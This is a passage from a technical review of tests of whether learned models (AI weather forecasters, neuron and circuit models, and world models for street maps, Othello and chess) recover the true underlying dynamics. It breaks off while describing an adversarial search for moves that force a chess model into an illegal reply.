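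Chen and colleagues also tracked how kinetic energy moved between scales. In the physics-based ensemble, small scales lost energy during the forecast. They also lost energy in NeuralGCM, but less. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS small scales gained energy, and in FourCastNet 3 the change stayed near zero. Yet these three models had more realistic amounts of energy at each scale than NeuralGCM, so comparing spectra alone would have ranked them higher. Some of the loss in the physics-based ensemble may be noise in its starting states dying away, whereas the learned models started from ERA5.

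All of these forecasts started at midnight UTC on 26 June 2021, which Chen and colleagues picked because thunderstorm activity was strong over North America. Fifty runs from one date describe that date well, but they can't show how much the results vary with season or weather.

### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a weather network on ERA5 in the usual way, to predict the atmosphere 24 hours ahead. They then trained an identical network with the inputs and outputs swapped, so that it predicted the atmosphere 24 hours earlier, a task that should be close to impossible. They fed each prediction back in as the next input to extend the forecasts further into the future and the "backcasts" further into the past.

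They scored the forecasts and the backcasts by the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual maps after subtracting the normal value for each place and date. Forecasters conventionally count a prediction as skilful while this correlation stays above 0.6. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather, the forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5.

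The past is harder to predict than the future, and it is surprising that backcasting works at all. Friction and mixing smooth out differences, so running them in reverse amplifies every tiny error. When heat spreads along a rod, a temperature ripple with wavenumber k (higher for finer ripples) shrinks as e^(−κk²t), where κ is the rate of diffusion. In reverse it grows as e^(κk²t), so the finest ripples become huge almost at once. In Lorenz 63, an error of 0.001 takes about 7.6 time units to reach size 1 going forwards, but less than 0.5 going backwards. The backward error also drives the state off the attractor. An ordinary solver that runs the equations in reverse therefore fails very quickly.

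A network trained on examples does something different from a solver. Take the river rule again, but with random daily rain whose average has been subtracted:

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + random input

Solving this equation backwards without knowing the rain means dividing by 0.8, so any error grows by a quarter with each step. But the best estimate of yesterday's departure from average, given today's, is 0.8 y(t), which is as accurate as the best estimate of tomorrow's. A network trained on pairs of days would learn this estimate, and its backcasts would decay towards the average.

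Hassanzadeh and colleagues give essentially this explanation. A weather dataset omits the smallest and fastest motions, where most irreversible mixing happens. What remains looks much like a system with random inputs, which is far easier to reverse than the full equations. They call this omission coarse-graining and argue that it also explains the missing butterfly effect and much of the accuracy of AI weather forecasts.

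If irreversible processes explain why backcasts lose skill sooner than forecasts, the gap should be widest where those processes are strongest. The ERA5 network showed this pattern for winds near 250 hPa. Forecasts stayed skilful 1.91 times as long as backcasts in the tropics, where moist convection is intense, compared with 1.36 times in the northern mid-latitudes and 1.42 times in the southern mid-latitudes. The pattern was less consistent in networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model.

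### Eight slow variables and 256 fast ones

Nobody can add the missing motions to ERA5, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to an artificial system in which they could include or remove them at will. The two-scale Lorenz 96 system has eight slow variables X in a ring, like large weather patterns around a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables Y, which makes 256. With the usual settings,

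dX(i)/dt = X(i−1) [ X(i+1) − X(i−2) ] − X(i) + 20 − Σ Y(i, j)

dY(i, j)/dt = −100 Y(i, j+1) [ Y(i, j+2) − Y(i, j−1) ] − 10 Y(i, j) + X(i)

where the sum runs over the 32 fast variables attached to X(i). The damping term is ten times stronger for the fast variables. By convention, one time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

The 12 trained networks had the same design. Half predicted forwards and half backwards. Half received only the slow variables, and the others received all 264 variables. The prediction step was one, five or ten times the solver's step.

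The networks with only slow variables and the longest step behaved like the AI weather models. They forecast well, produced usable backcasts, and amplified small perturbations at a rate that didn't depend on the perturbations' size. The networks with all the variables and the shortest step behaved like the true equations. Their backcasts blew up, and tiny perturbations grew very rapidly. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

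The Lyapunov exponents, measured over a short window and using only the slow variables, changed in the same way:

| System or network | Exponent per time unit |
|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 |
| Network with all variables, shortest step | 26.8 |
| Network with slow variables only, shortest step | 3.05 |
| Network with slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 |

All 12 networks were trained on mean squared error, which undermines the suggestion that this kind of training removes the butterfly effect by blurring the predictions. The way a reanalysis mixes observations with a model cannot be the cause either, because the effect was also missing from networks trained on PlaSim, a model that has the effect and involves no observations.

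The claim about forecast accuracy is less secure. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the complete networks' poorer forecasts to faster error growth. But at every step length, these networks' errors were already six to seven times larger than the others' after a single prediction, before errors could grow. The complete networks had strictly more information about the slow variables, so in principle they could have matched the others by ignoring the rest. They probably didn't because 256 of the 264 numbers they had to predict were fast variables, which left only 3% of the training score for the slow ones. The exponents show that errors also grow faster in the complete networks, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the larger initial error. Testing a network that receives all the variables but is trained to predict only the slow ones would help separate them.

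### From 24-hour steps to one-hour steps

A similar test was possible on Pangu-Weather, a leading weather model, because Huawei released separate versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. Forecasters normally combine the versions and use the 24-hour one as much as possible, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small perturbations grew slowly in the 24-hour version, but in the 1-hour version they grew fast, and the smallest grew fastest, almost as in a physics-based model.

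A shorter step captures faster motions, but it also makes the network run on its own output more often. A nine-day forecast takes nine steps with the 24-hour version and 216 with the 1-hour version, and errors can build up at each step. Some of the lost skill surely comes from this repetition. The rapid growth of perturbations is also hard to reconcile with the Lorenz 96 results, where shortening the step did not restore the butterfly effect as long as the fast variables were missing. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve individual thunderstorms, however short the step.

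Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have found the true butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, and they report several reasons for caution:

- The 1-hour version produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 itself contains.
- It could become unstable near the poles, so they left out latitudes above 60° when they averaged the growth.
- The fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining, as it does in physics-based models.

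Tests at higher numerical precision, and a check that identical starting states gave identical forecasts, ruled out rounding noise as the main cause. The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days is well supported, but it is much less clear that errors grow quickly in the 1-hour version for the same reason as in the atmosphere.

### Is the missing signature a fault?

This probably does little harm to forecasts of next week's weather. Measurements of the atmosphere contain errors much larger than the perturbations in these tests, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large perturbations grow similarly in AI and physics-based models. They compare the missing motions to sound waves, which many conventional weather models filter out. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because thunderstorms and other small-scale motions affect the weather, while sound waves hardly do.

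A weather model in which errors of every size grow at the same rate would be seriously flawed for studying how far ahead anyone could ever predict the weather. Better measurements would always allow longer forecasts in such a model, so it would imply that prediction has no limit, whether or not the atmosphere has one.

The networks are better described as having learned a rule for large-scale weather, with the average effect of the small scales built in, than as having learned only sequences of weather patterns that can be run equally well in either direction. Skilful backcasts might suggest the second description, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject it, partly because of experiments such as Hakim and Masanam's, in which Pangu-Weather responded realistically to imposed heating. The rule could be correct for the part of the atmosphere that the data describe, even though it does not recover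 the dynamics of the whole.

A rule that predicts the slow variables of Lorenz 96 without seeing the fast ones should include some randomness. Two states with the same slow variables but different fast ones soon diverge in their slow variables too. A network that returns a single answer must give both states the same forecast, so it misses real uncertainty. A probabilistic network can represent that uncertainty by drawing random numbers. But when Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested their own probabilistic network for the butterfly effect, they followed Selz and Craig in using the same random numbers for every run, so that only the starting states differed. This isolates the growth of initial errors, but it also removes the variation that could represent the missing fast motions. For these models it seems fairer to test whether the full spread of the forecasts matches the size of their actual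 errors, although a model could pass that test without any butterfly effect.

Climate simulation is riskier, because a model has to run for decades and respond to conditions outside its training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which simplified learned models with missing variables failed to respond correctly to outside influences. They expect the loss of small-scale physics to matter most in climate simulation, but none of their own experiments tests this.

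The judgment also depends on what the network is compared with. The true equations are available for PlaSim and Lorenz 96, so a network trained on either system that lacks the butterfly effect definitely differs from its source. For the real atmosphere, nobody can rerun the same week of weather with one small change, so the expected growth of tiny errors comes mainly from physics-based models, which have known shortcomings.

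## Simulated systems whose equations are withheld from the learner

Hassanzadeh and colleagues could show exactly where their Lorenz 96 networks went wrong because they had the true equations. Other researchers have designed experiments around this advantage. They simulate a system from known equations and train a model on only the part that an observer could have measured. Then they freeze the model, including its size and settings, and compare it with the variables and equations they held back. Freezing the model first matters because choosing the network whose hidden state best matches the truth would use information that nobody has about a real system.

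### The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron

A nerve cell has a voltage V across its membrane. Channels in the membrane let in sodium, which raises the voltage, and let out potassium, which lowers it again. Hodgkin and Huxley described the channels with three gates, m, h and n, each between 0 and 1. When the voltage rises, m opens the sodium channels within a fraction of a millisecond, h closes them more slowly, and n opens the potassium channels. With the standard values for the squid's nerve fibre, in millivolts and milliseconds, the equations are

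dV/dt = I − 120 m³h (V − 50) − 36 n⁴ (V + 77) − 0.3 (V + 54.4)

dm/dt = ( m∞(V) − m ) / τ(V)

where I is the injected current, m∞(V) is the value at which m settles if the voltage stays at V, and the time constant τ(V) sets how long it takes to get there. The other two gates follow the same kind of equation with their own settling values and time constants.

Experimenters have two standard ways to study gates they can't see. In current clamp, they inject a chosen current and record the voltage. In voltage clamp, they hold the voltage at chosen levels and record the current. Voltage clamp makes the gates easier to study because the gates can no longer change the voltage that drives them.

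Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings of both kinds. Their network received 15 ms of current and voltage and predicted the response over the next 20 ms. Its hidden state had between one and six numbers, called latent dimensions. They gave the network substantial help by making each number relax towards a voltage-dependent level, as a real gate does. But they withheld the number of gates, how fast each one moved and how the gates combined to produce the currents.

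After freezing each network, they fitted a decoder, a probe that estimates the gates from the hidden state and the voltage together. They then ran their four tests, ranging from prediction to agreement with the true equations.

### Predicting the response and decoding the gates

The prediction error here is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the response, averaged over the two kinds of clamp. R² is the share of variance in the true gates that the decoder explains.

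| Latent dimensions | Prediction error | Windows with the right number of spikes | Gate R² on new protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 27% | – |
| 2 | 0.552 | 27% | – |
| 3 | 0.455 | 32% | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 37% | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 49% | 0.806 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 52% | 0.841 |

The error falls sharply as the number of dimensions increases to three, and slowly after that. With three dimensions, five training runs from different random starts gave almost identical errors, with a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.039 with two. The network may have recovered the number of gates, which is three, but these results don't establish that.

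Decoding the gates accurately on familiar protocols doesn't confirm that the model stores them as three separate variables. With three dimensions the gates decode at an R² of 0.995, but in one training run a single dimension reached 0.937. One number and a voltage can't store three independent variables, but they can give good estimates of all three as long as the gates rise and fall together as they did in training. New protocols, such as slow ramps and sums of sine waves, break that pattern, and the R² with three dimensions drops to 0.378.

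Extra dimensions improve performance on new protocols, although three directions still account for at least 95% of the hidden state's variance in 13 of the 15 larger networks. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model with no built-in neuron physics, did even better on new protocols, with an R² of 0.916.

Much of the decoder's success in current clamp also comes from the voltage. With three dimensions and the measured voltage, the decoder reaches an R² of 0.894 for m. With the network's own predicted voltage it reaches 0.410, and with the hidden state alone 0.045. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate what the network tracks when it runs by itself.

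### The right gate at the wrong speed

Voltage clamp avoids this confusion because the experimenter sets the voltage. As an input-only baseline, the voltage alone already predicts m with an R² of 0.976. Adding the hidden state raises this to between 0.992 and 0.994, so the hidden state carries information about the gate.

To see whether the decoded gate also moves correctly, Zang and colleagues worked out its rate of change from the network's own update rule:

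dm̂/dt = (∂r/∂z) · dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) · dV/dt

Here m̂ is the decoded gate, r is the decoder and z is the hidden state. The last term is zero while the voltage is constant. They compared this rate with the true rate at the same 39,616 points used to score the decoding. The R² was 0.271 with three dimensions, 0.303 with five and 0.109 with six. In the three-dimensional networks, the decoded rate increased by only about 0.22 for each unit increase in the true rate. The results for the slower gates were much better, at about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h.

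A poor decoder could produce such a result, so Zang and colleagues checked the method on a case with a known answer. They transformed the exact gates with invertible formulas and ran the same analysis. It recovered the rate of m with an R² of 0.995 for a linear transformation and 0.970 for a nonlinear one. When they fitted the decoder to the rates as well as the gates, the decoded gates got worse, and the error in the rates never fell below 73% of the rates' typical size.

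The gap appears in more than one network. S4D decoded m at 0.993 but its rate at only 0.406, and two other designs did worse. Halving the time step didn't close the gap.

A separate comparison shows why the test has to include interventions. Zang and colleagues trained two versions of a method that searches for compact equations, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without. On new protocols, the gates could be decoded about equally well from both versions (0.735 and 0.740). Under voltage clamp, the version with the command predicted the rates of change of its own hidden variables with an R² of 0.628. The version without it scored −0.124, which is worse than always predicting the average.

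### Why small errors matter more for fast gates

An exact formula shows how a nearly perfect gate can have a badly wrong rate. Write the true rule as f(m) = (m∞ − m)/τ and let the decoded gate be m̂ = m + e, where e is the state error. Adding and subtracting f(m̂) splits the error in the rate into two parts:

dm̂/dt − f(m) = [ dm̂/dt − f(m̂) ] + [ f(m̂) − f(m) ]

The first bracket is the rule error, the amount by which the decoded gate deviates from the Hodgkin–Huxley rule at its decoded value. The second is (m∞ − m̂)/τ − (m∞ − m)/τ, which equals −e/τ.

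A state error of 0.01, or 1% of a gate's range, adds 0.1 per ms to the error in the gate's rate of change if the time constant is 0.1 ms, but only 0.002 per ms if it is 5 ms. With the same decoding accuracy, this contribution is therefore fifty times larger for the faster gate. The data fit this pattern. Although m itself decoded equally well throughout, its decoded and true rates were almost uncorrelated (0.03 to 0.06) where its time constant was below about 0.16 ms, while the correlation was about 0.75 above that.

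The two parts can also cancel. If the decoded gate is always 0.01 too high, it still changes at the right rate, because a constant offset doesn't affect the rate. With a time constant of 0.1 ms, the second part is −0.1 and the rule error is +0.1. If the rule error were −0.1 instead, the total would be −0.2, with the same state error. Two decoders with nearly identical scores for the gate can therefore have very different errors in the rate.

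It is less clear which part dominates in the trained networks. In one check of the five three-dimensional networks, the amplified state error was about 0.68 times the typical true rate and the rule error only 0.21 times. This suggests the networks follow roughly the right rule from slightly wrong values. In another check, Zang and colleagues started the true equation from the network's own decoded value and compared its change over the next 0.1 ms with the network's. The two changes agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.14. But this comparison also penalises harmless offsets. If a gate has settled and the decoder reads it slightly too high, the true equation immediately moves the value back down, while the network correctly holds it steady.

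An error in the speed of m may hardly affect voltage predictions. The gate settles so quickly that neuroscientists often simplify the equations by setting m equal to m∞(V) at every moment. If a network does something similar, learning the true speed would improve its predictions little. The error would matter much more if someone used the network to predict the effect of a drug that slows the sodium gate.

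### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested one small set of equations using a simulated larval zebrafish with a body, eyes and a brain circuit that turns moving stripes into swimming. They recorded 36 units of the circuit under four patterns of motion. They used three patterns for training and test data and held out the fourth as an unfamiliar stimulus.

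Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote up to 500 candidate models per search by repeatedly revising the code of earlier ones. The search ranked candidates by their prediction error on the familiar patterns. Lueckmann and colleagues ran one search with no information about the circuit and a second with a wiring diagram. The diagram showed which units connect, but not the strength of each connection or whether it excites or inhibits.

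They compared the winners with the true circuit in two ways. The effective connectivity from unit j to unit i is

J(i, j) = ∂a(i, t+1) / ∂a(j, t)

where a is activity, so it measures how much a small change in one unit alters another a millisecond later. They averaged this over 11 levels of activity and took the overall distance from the true table. For the impulse responses, they switched on one unit, or all of them, with no visual input, and followed the activity for 256 ms.

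| | Best, no diagram | Best, with diagram | Median of top 50, no diagram | Median of top 50, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on unfamiliar stimulus | 0.140 | 0.00027 | 0.0083 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse-response error at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.00005 is negligible. The same model's error was almost 3,000 times larger on the unfamiliar stimulus. In the true circuit, a middle layer of neurons responds to the layer before it. The model without the diagram instead predicted the middle layer's activity mostly from the same layer's recent activity, which works well as long as the activity changes in familiar ways.

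The medians only partly support Lueckmann and colleagues' suggestion that a low error on unfamiliar stimuli is a strong sign of the correct mechanism. Without the diagram, the typical top-50 model's error on the unfamiliar stimulus was about one-seventeenth of the best-scoring model's, but its connectivity error was only 9% lower. A model can evidently have a fairly low error on one new stimulus while most of its connections are wrong.

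Some of the improvement in connectivity came directly from the prompt, which stated that the middle layer doesn't depend on its own past. The search still had to find the sign and strength of the connections into that layer, and did. The connectivity test sets every unit to the same activity with no visual input, which probably never happens in the training data, so a model could do badly on the test and still have roughly the right connections in ordinary conditions.

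Prediction error can rank models badly if an important input is missing. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, its predictions were worse than repeating the last observed activity, so someone comparing models on neural activity alone would have rejected the correct equations. Without input the circuit's activity decays to rest, while in the recording the moving stripes kept it going.

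### Between a replica and a memorizer

It is hard to tell from a score alone whether a model's predictions are good enough to suggest that it learned the dynamics. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, addressed this by placing models on a scale between an exact replica of the true system and a memorizer, which finds the most similar stored state and repeats what followed it. They tested TD-MPC2, a world model, meaning a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. It had to swing up a simulated pendulum that obeys

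d²θ/dt² = −ω² sin θ − γ dθ/dt + κu

where θ is the angle, u is the applied control, and ω, γ and κ set the strength of gravity, damping and control. The score is

1 − (total distance between predicted and true paths) / (total distance the true paths moved from their starting points)

The replica scores 1, and a model that predicts no motion scores 0. The bottom of the scale is the best of four simple competitors: two kinds of memorizer, an untrained network and the prediction of no motion. Francisco and colleagues trained 35 networks, five for each of seven settings. For the standard setting, the averages were:

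| Steps ahead | Trained network | Best simple competitor | Error after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 | 2.09 |

At 10 steps, the network was about two fifths of the way from the memorizer to the replica, and networks in six of the seven settings beat the memorizer by a statistically significant margin. At 25 steps, no network was significantly better than predicting no motion.

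To interpret the scores, Francisco and colleagues also ran the true simulator with altered gravity, damping and control. At 10 steps, the simulator scored 0.95 with small alterations and 0.59 with the largest, which was about the same as the trained network's score. They caution that equal scores don't mean the network learned an equal share of the physics.

For the last column of the table, Francisco and colleagues changed the network's hidden state, made the matching change in the simulator, and compared the predicted motion with the simulator's. A network that didn't respond to the change would have an error of 1. At 10 and 25 steps the average error was above 1 in all seven settings, so the networks' predictions were worse than predicting no response. The researchers changed the hidden states only within a limited set of directions and used a linear translation to read out the result.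 They also used unusually fast-moving states that weren't in the training data. Their experiment therefore can't rule out that the network represents the physics in a more complicated way, or that it responds correctly in states like those it was trained on.

The score also has a weakness in its distance measure, the discrete Fréchet distance, which barely penalizes a model for tracing the right path too slowly. This distance is often described as the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, each at its own speed, without either turning back. The decoded sodium gate failed in this way, reaching roughly the right values at the wrong rate. Beating the memorizer on this score is good evidence against pure lookup, but quite weak evidence that the network has learned the pendulum's equation.

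### Simulated circuits that perform a task

Neuroscientists have for some time tested models of brain recordings on simulated systems whose equations are withheld from the model. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) describes a typical setup, where a chaotic system with 3 or 10 variables drives the random firing of 10 or 100 simulated neurons. The model receives only the spikes and has to reconstruct the system that drove them. Researchers know the equations of such systems, but unlike a brain, the systems don't perform a task, and they receive little or no outside input.

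In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026; an earlier version was the 2025 *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*), Versteeg, McCart and colleagues replaced the chaotic systems with networks trained to perform tasks. In the simplest of the five tasks, a network stores the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. The trained network holds each of the eight possible combinations as a stable state near one corner of a cube. The researchers simulate spikes from this network, train a second model to reproduce them, and compare that model with the original network.

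They found that a model could reproduce the activity well while adding structure that the true circuit didn't have. An ordinary probe misses this, because it predicts the true variables from the hidden state and can ignore whatever else is in there. Versteeg and colleagues reverse the direction and predict the model's hidden state from the true one:

ẑ ≈ A z + b

where ẑ is the model's hidden state, z is the true one, and A and b are fitted. The share of variance explained, which they call State R², falls if the model has invented something.

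In a task based on memory in the hippocampus, the true network stored a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation. As the reconstructing model got larger, its score for the neurons' firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92. But the larger model's hidden states separated the two stimuli by level of activity instead of timing. A neuroscientist who chose the model by how well it reconstructed the recording would have been most likely to draw the wrong conclusion about how the circuit stores the stimulus.

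The other main failure occurs when a model must also infer the circuit's outside inputs. In the three-channel task, models could produce hidden activity almost identical to the true network's whether or not they inferred the inputs accurately. Only those with accurate inputs had the right stable and unstable states, while the rest had none of the relevant ones. A model with inaccurate inputs infers a steady outside input that holds the activity in place, instead of storing the memory in its own dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues call this dynamical misattribution.

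Supplying the true inputs doesn't guarantee a good test. In an arm-reaching task, even a linear model appeared to capture the hidden activity, although the same kind of model had failed on the simpler memory task. The inputs included constantly changing signals from the muscles and eyes, and much of the activity followed them.

Most of the toolkit's scores compare patterns of activity instead of the rules that generate them. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the rules directly where the true network's design allows it. They do estimate Lyapunov exponents, and in the memory task, models with 8 to 16 dimensions came closest to the true value. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton thesis, reports that in a decision-making task, models could fit the data without preserving the true network's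 timescales.

### From simulators to real recordings

Failures on clean simulators are probably more informative about real data than successes. In the neuron study, the network had noise-free recordings, one fixed set of parameters and equations of nearly the right form, but it still got the fast gate's rate wrong. A similar network would probably do no better on a real nerve cell, which has unknown channels and electrical noise. The success of the wiring diagram in the zebrafish is less certain to carry over, since the experimenters recorded all 36 units perfectly and supplied every relevant input.

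Noise may not be the largest obstacle. When Zang and colleagues added 40% noise to their recordings and cut the samples in each history by a factor of 50, the three-dimensional network's prediction error rose only from 0.443 to 0.524. The gates' scores on new protocols fell by about 0.03 to 0.04. Changing the neuron's parameters by 10% raised the error by 5% to 13%.

Unrecorded neurons could be a bigger problem. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), a reconstruction from a very sparse sample of neurons can be very inaccurate, even if the researcher knows the equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the hidden variables. With real recordings, the researcher knows neither, so a wrong reconstruction may reflect which neurons the electrodes happened to reach more than a flaw in the model.

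Simulations can also show which checks to trust when the true system is unknown. Versteeg and colleagues tested a score called cycle-consistency, which measures how well a model's hidden state can be recovered from its own predicted firing rates. Any part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the rates can't be recovered from them, and the model may have invented it. Across 35 models of the memory task, the score closely tracked State R² without needing access to the true circuit. But models with badly wrong inputs often scored well, and there is no comparable check for inputs.

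Experimenters can reduce that ambiguity by controlling some of the inputs. Zang and colleagues picked three of their voltage protocols from 60 candidates, choosing those where the predicted response depended most on the hidden state and two trained networks disagreed most. The search used no information about the gates, so a laboratory could do the same with a real cell. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend testing models of real brains on new stimuli or direct perturbations, and using wiring diagrams where they exist.

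*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) applies a related idea to recordings from inside the human brain during electrical stimulation. It gives mathematical conditions under which the data determine the hidden states up to a linear transformation and a shift. These conditions include that the data also cover periods without stimulation, and that measurement noise is independent of the hidden states and the stimulation. An experimenter can ensure both in a simulator, but the second is partly an assumption when recording from a patient's brain. The study also had to discard the channels at the stimulated sites because the stimulation saturates them.

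## Games, street maps and orbits with known rules

Zang and colleagues had to translate their network's hidden state into gates before they could compare it with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Researchers can test models of board games and street maps without looking inside them. The rules fix which moves are legal in every position, so a researcher can judge a model by the sequences of moves it allows. Models that almost never make an illegal move often do badly on this stricter test.

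### A corridor with four cells

For example, a corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A walker starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left (L) or right (R) at a time. Walking into an end wall is illegal. A model learns from records of legal walks, such as RRLR, but never sees the cell numbers.

The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states and moves and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and move. Its states are the four cells, plus a dead-end state for walks that have broken the rules.

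| Cell | Legal next moves | Legal pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | L, R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | L, R | LL, LR, RL |
| 4 | L | LL, LR |

Cells 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so checking one move can't distinguish them. Checking two moves can, because moving right twice is legal from cell 2 but hits the wall from cell 3.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this idea. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. The walks R and RRL are equivalent, since both end in cell 2, but R and RR are not. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one and illegal from the other. This defines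 a state entirely by what can follow it, so it does not matter which pattern of numbers a network uses to store cell 2.

### Compression and distinction

A model that allowed exactly the legal next moves after every possible history would have recovered the whole automaton, but a model that is nearly perfect on next moves can still be far from recovering it. Suppose a walker is equally likely to be in any cell of a 1,000-cell corridor. A model that always allows moves in both directions is wrong only at the two ends, so it is right 99.8% of the time without tracking the walker's position.

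In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a version of Connect-4 in which play continues until the board is full. They show two boards that no continuation shorter than four moves can tell apart, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves also fail to distinguish them. They propose two scores that test longer continuations. Since a language model gives every move some probability, they count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1%.

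Sequence compression tests whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The researcher samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

Sequence distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. The boundary between the states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first but not the second, cut off at the first move that separates them. For cells 2 and 3 it includes RR and RLRR. There are two parts to the score:

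- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

A model that treats cells 2 and 3 as one state, "the middle", has a recall of 0 on that pair. A model that accepts everything has a perfect compression score, so neither score is very informative alone.

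### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested these scores on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned each ride into a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks around the map. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

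| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the model trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of start and end points, 97% of its routes were the shortest path. But when two partial routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the model rarely allowed the same continuations after both.

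Its low recall is partly unfair, because a model trained only on shortest routes can correctly give a legal but roundabout turn less than 1% probability, which lowers the score even if the model has learned the street. The model trained on random walks avoids this problem because every legal turn appears in its training data. Its compression score of 0.50 also sounds worse than it is. If a typical continuation has 30 moves, each pair involves 900 checks, and one disagreement in about 1,300 checks would be enough to fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, this model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall. None of the models recovered the map at any threshold, but this one came fairly close.

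As a practical test, the experimenters forced the model to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that stayed legal to the end.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
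| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Rides in the shortest-route data average about 39 turns, so with detours at 1% of turns, only about a third of rides would include one. Roughly the same share of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the ride fail, whereas a driver who knew the map would find another route.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and long flyovers. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes by a model with an accurate internal map would not explain the result.

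Adding a second training task helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction*, the transformer also learns to predict its own next hidden state. On the same taxi data, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71, the highest among the four training methods it compares.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The source of the training data made an even bigger difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on artificially generated games. Both did well at predicting legal next moves. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on recall, while the other scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, the championship model completed 5% of games legally, while the other model completed 97%. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain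 little evidence about what the rules allow.

For language models, the team used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far permit. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on recall. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best compression score, 0.53. These models are long out of date, and the low scores may partly reflect unreliable answers rather than systematic confusion about the state. Each compression test compared five pairs of judgments, so a model that got one judgment in six wrong at random would score about 0.21 from those errors alone.

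*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) applies similar logic to chess positions predicted by language models. It compares the legal move sequences from the predicted position with those from the true one. This weights a mistake by how much it changes the legal moves, whereas counting wrong squares treats a misplaced king and a misplaced pawn alike.

### Forcing an illegal move in chess

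In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (ICLR 2026), Balogh and Jelasity search for rare faults that random sampling can miss. They test whether a model is sound, meaning that the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A sound model need not know all the legal moves, so soundness is a more modest target than recovering the full rules, which is impossible in general from examples alone.

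The attacker plays White against the model and makes only legal moves. For each legal move a, it looks up the highest probability that the model would give to any illegal reply b, then plays the move for which this is greatest:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | history, a) ]

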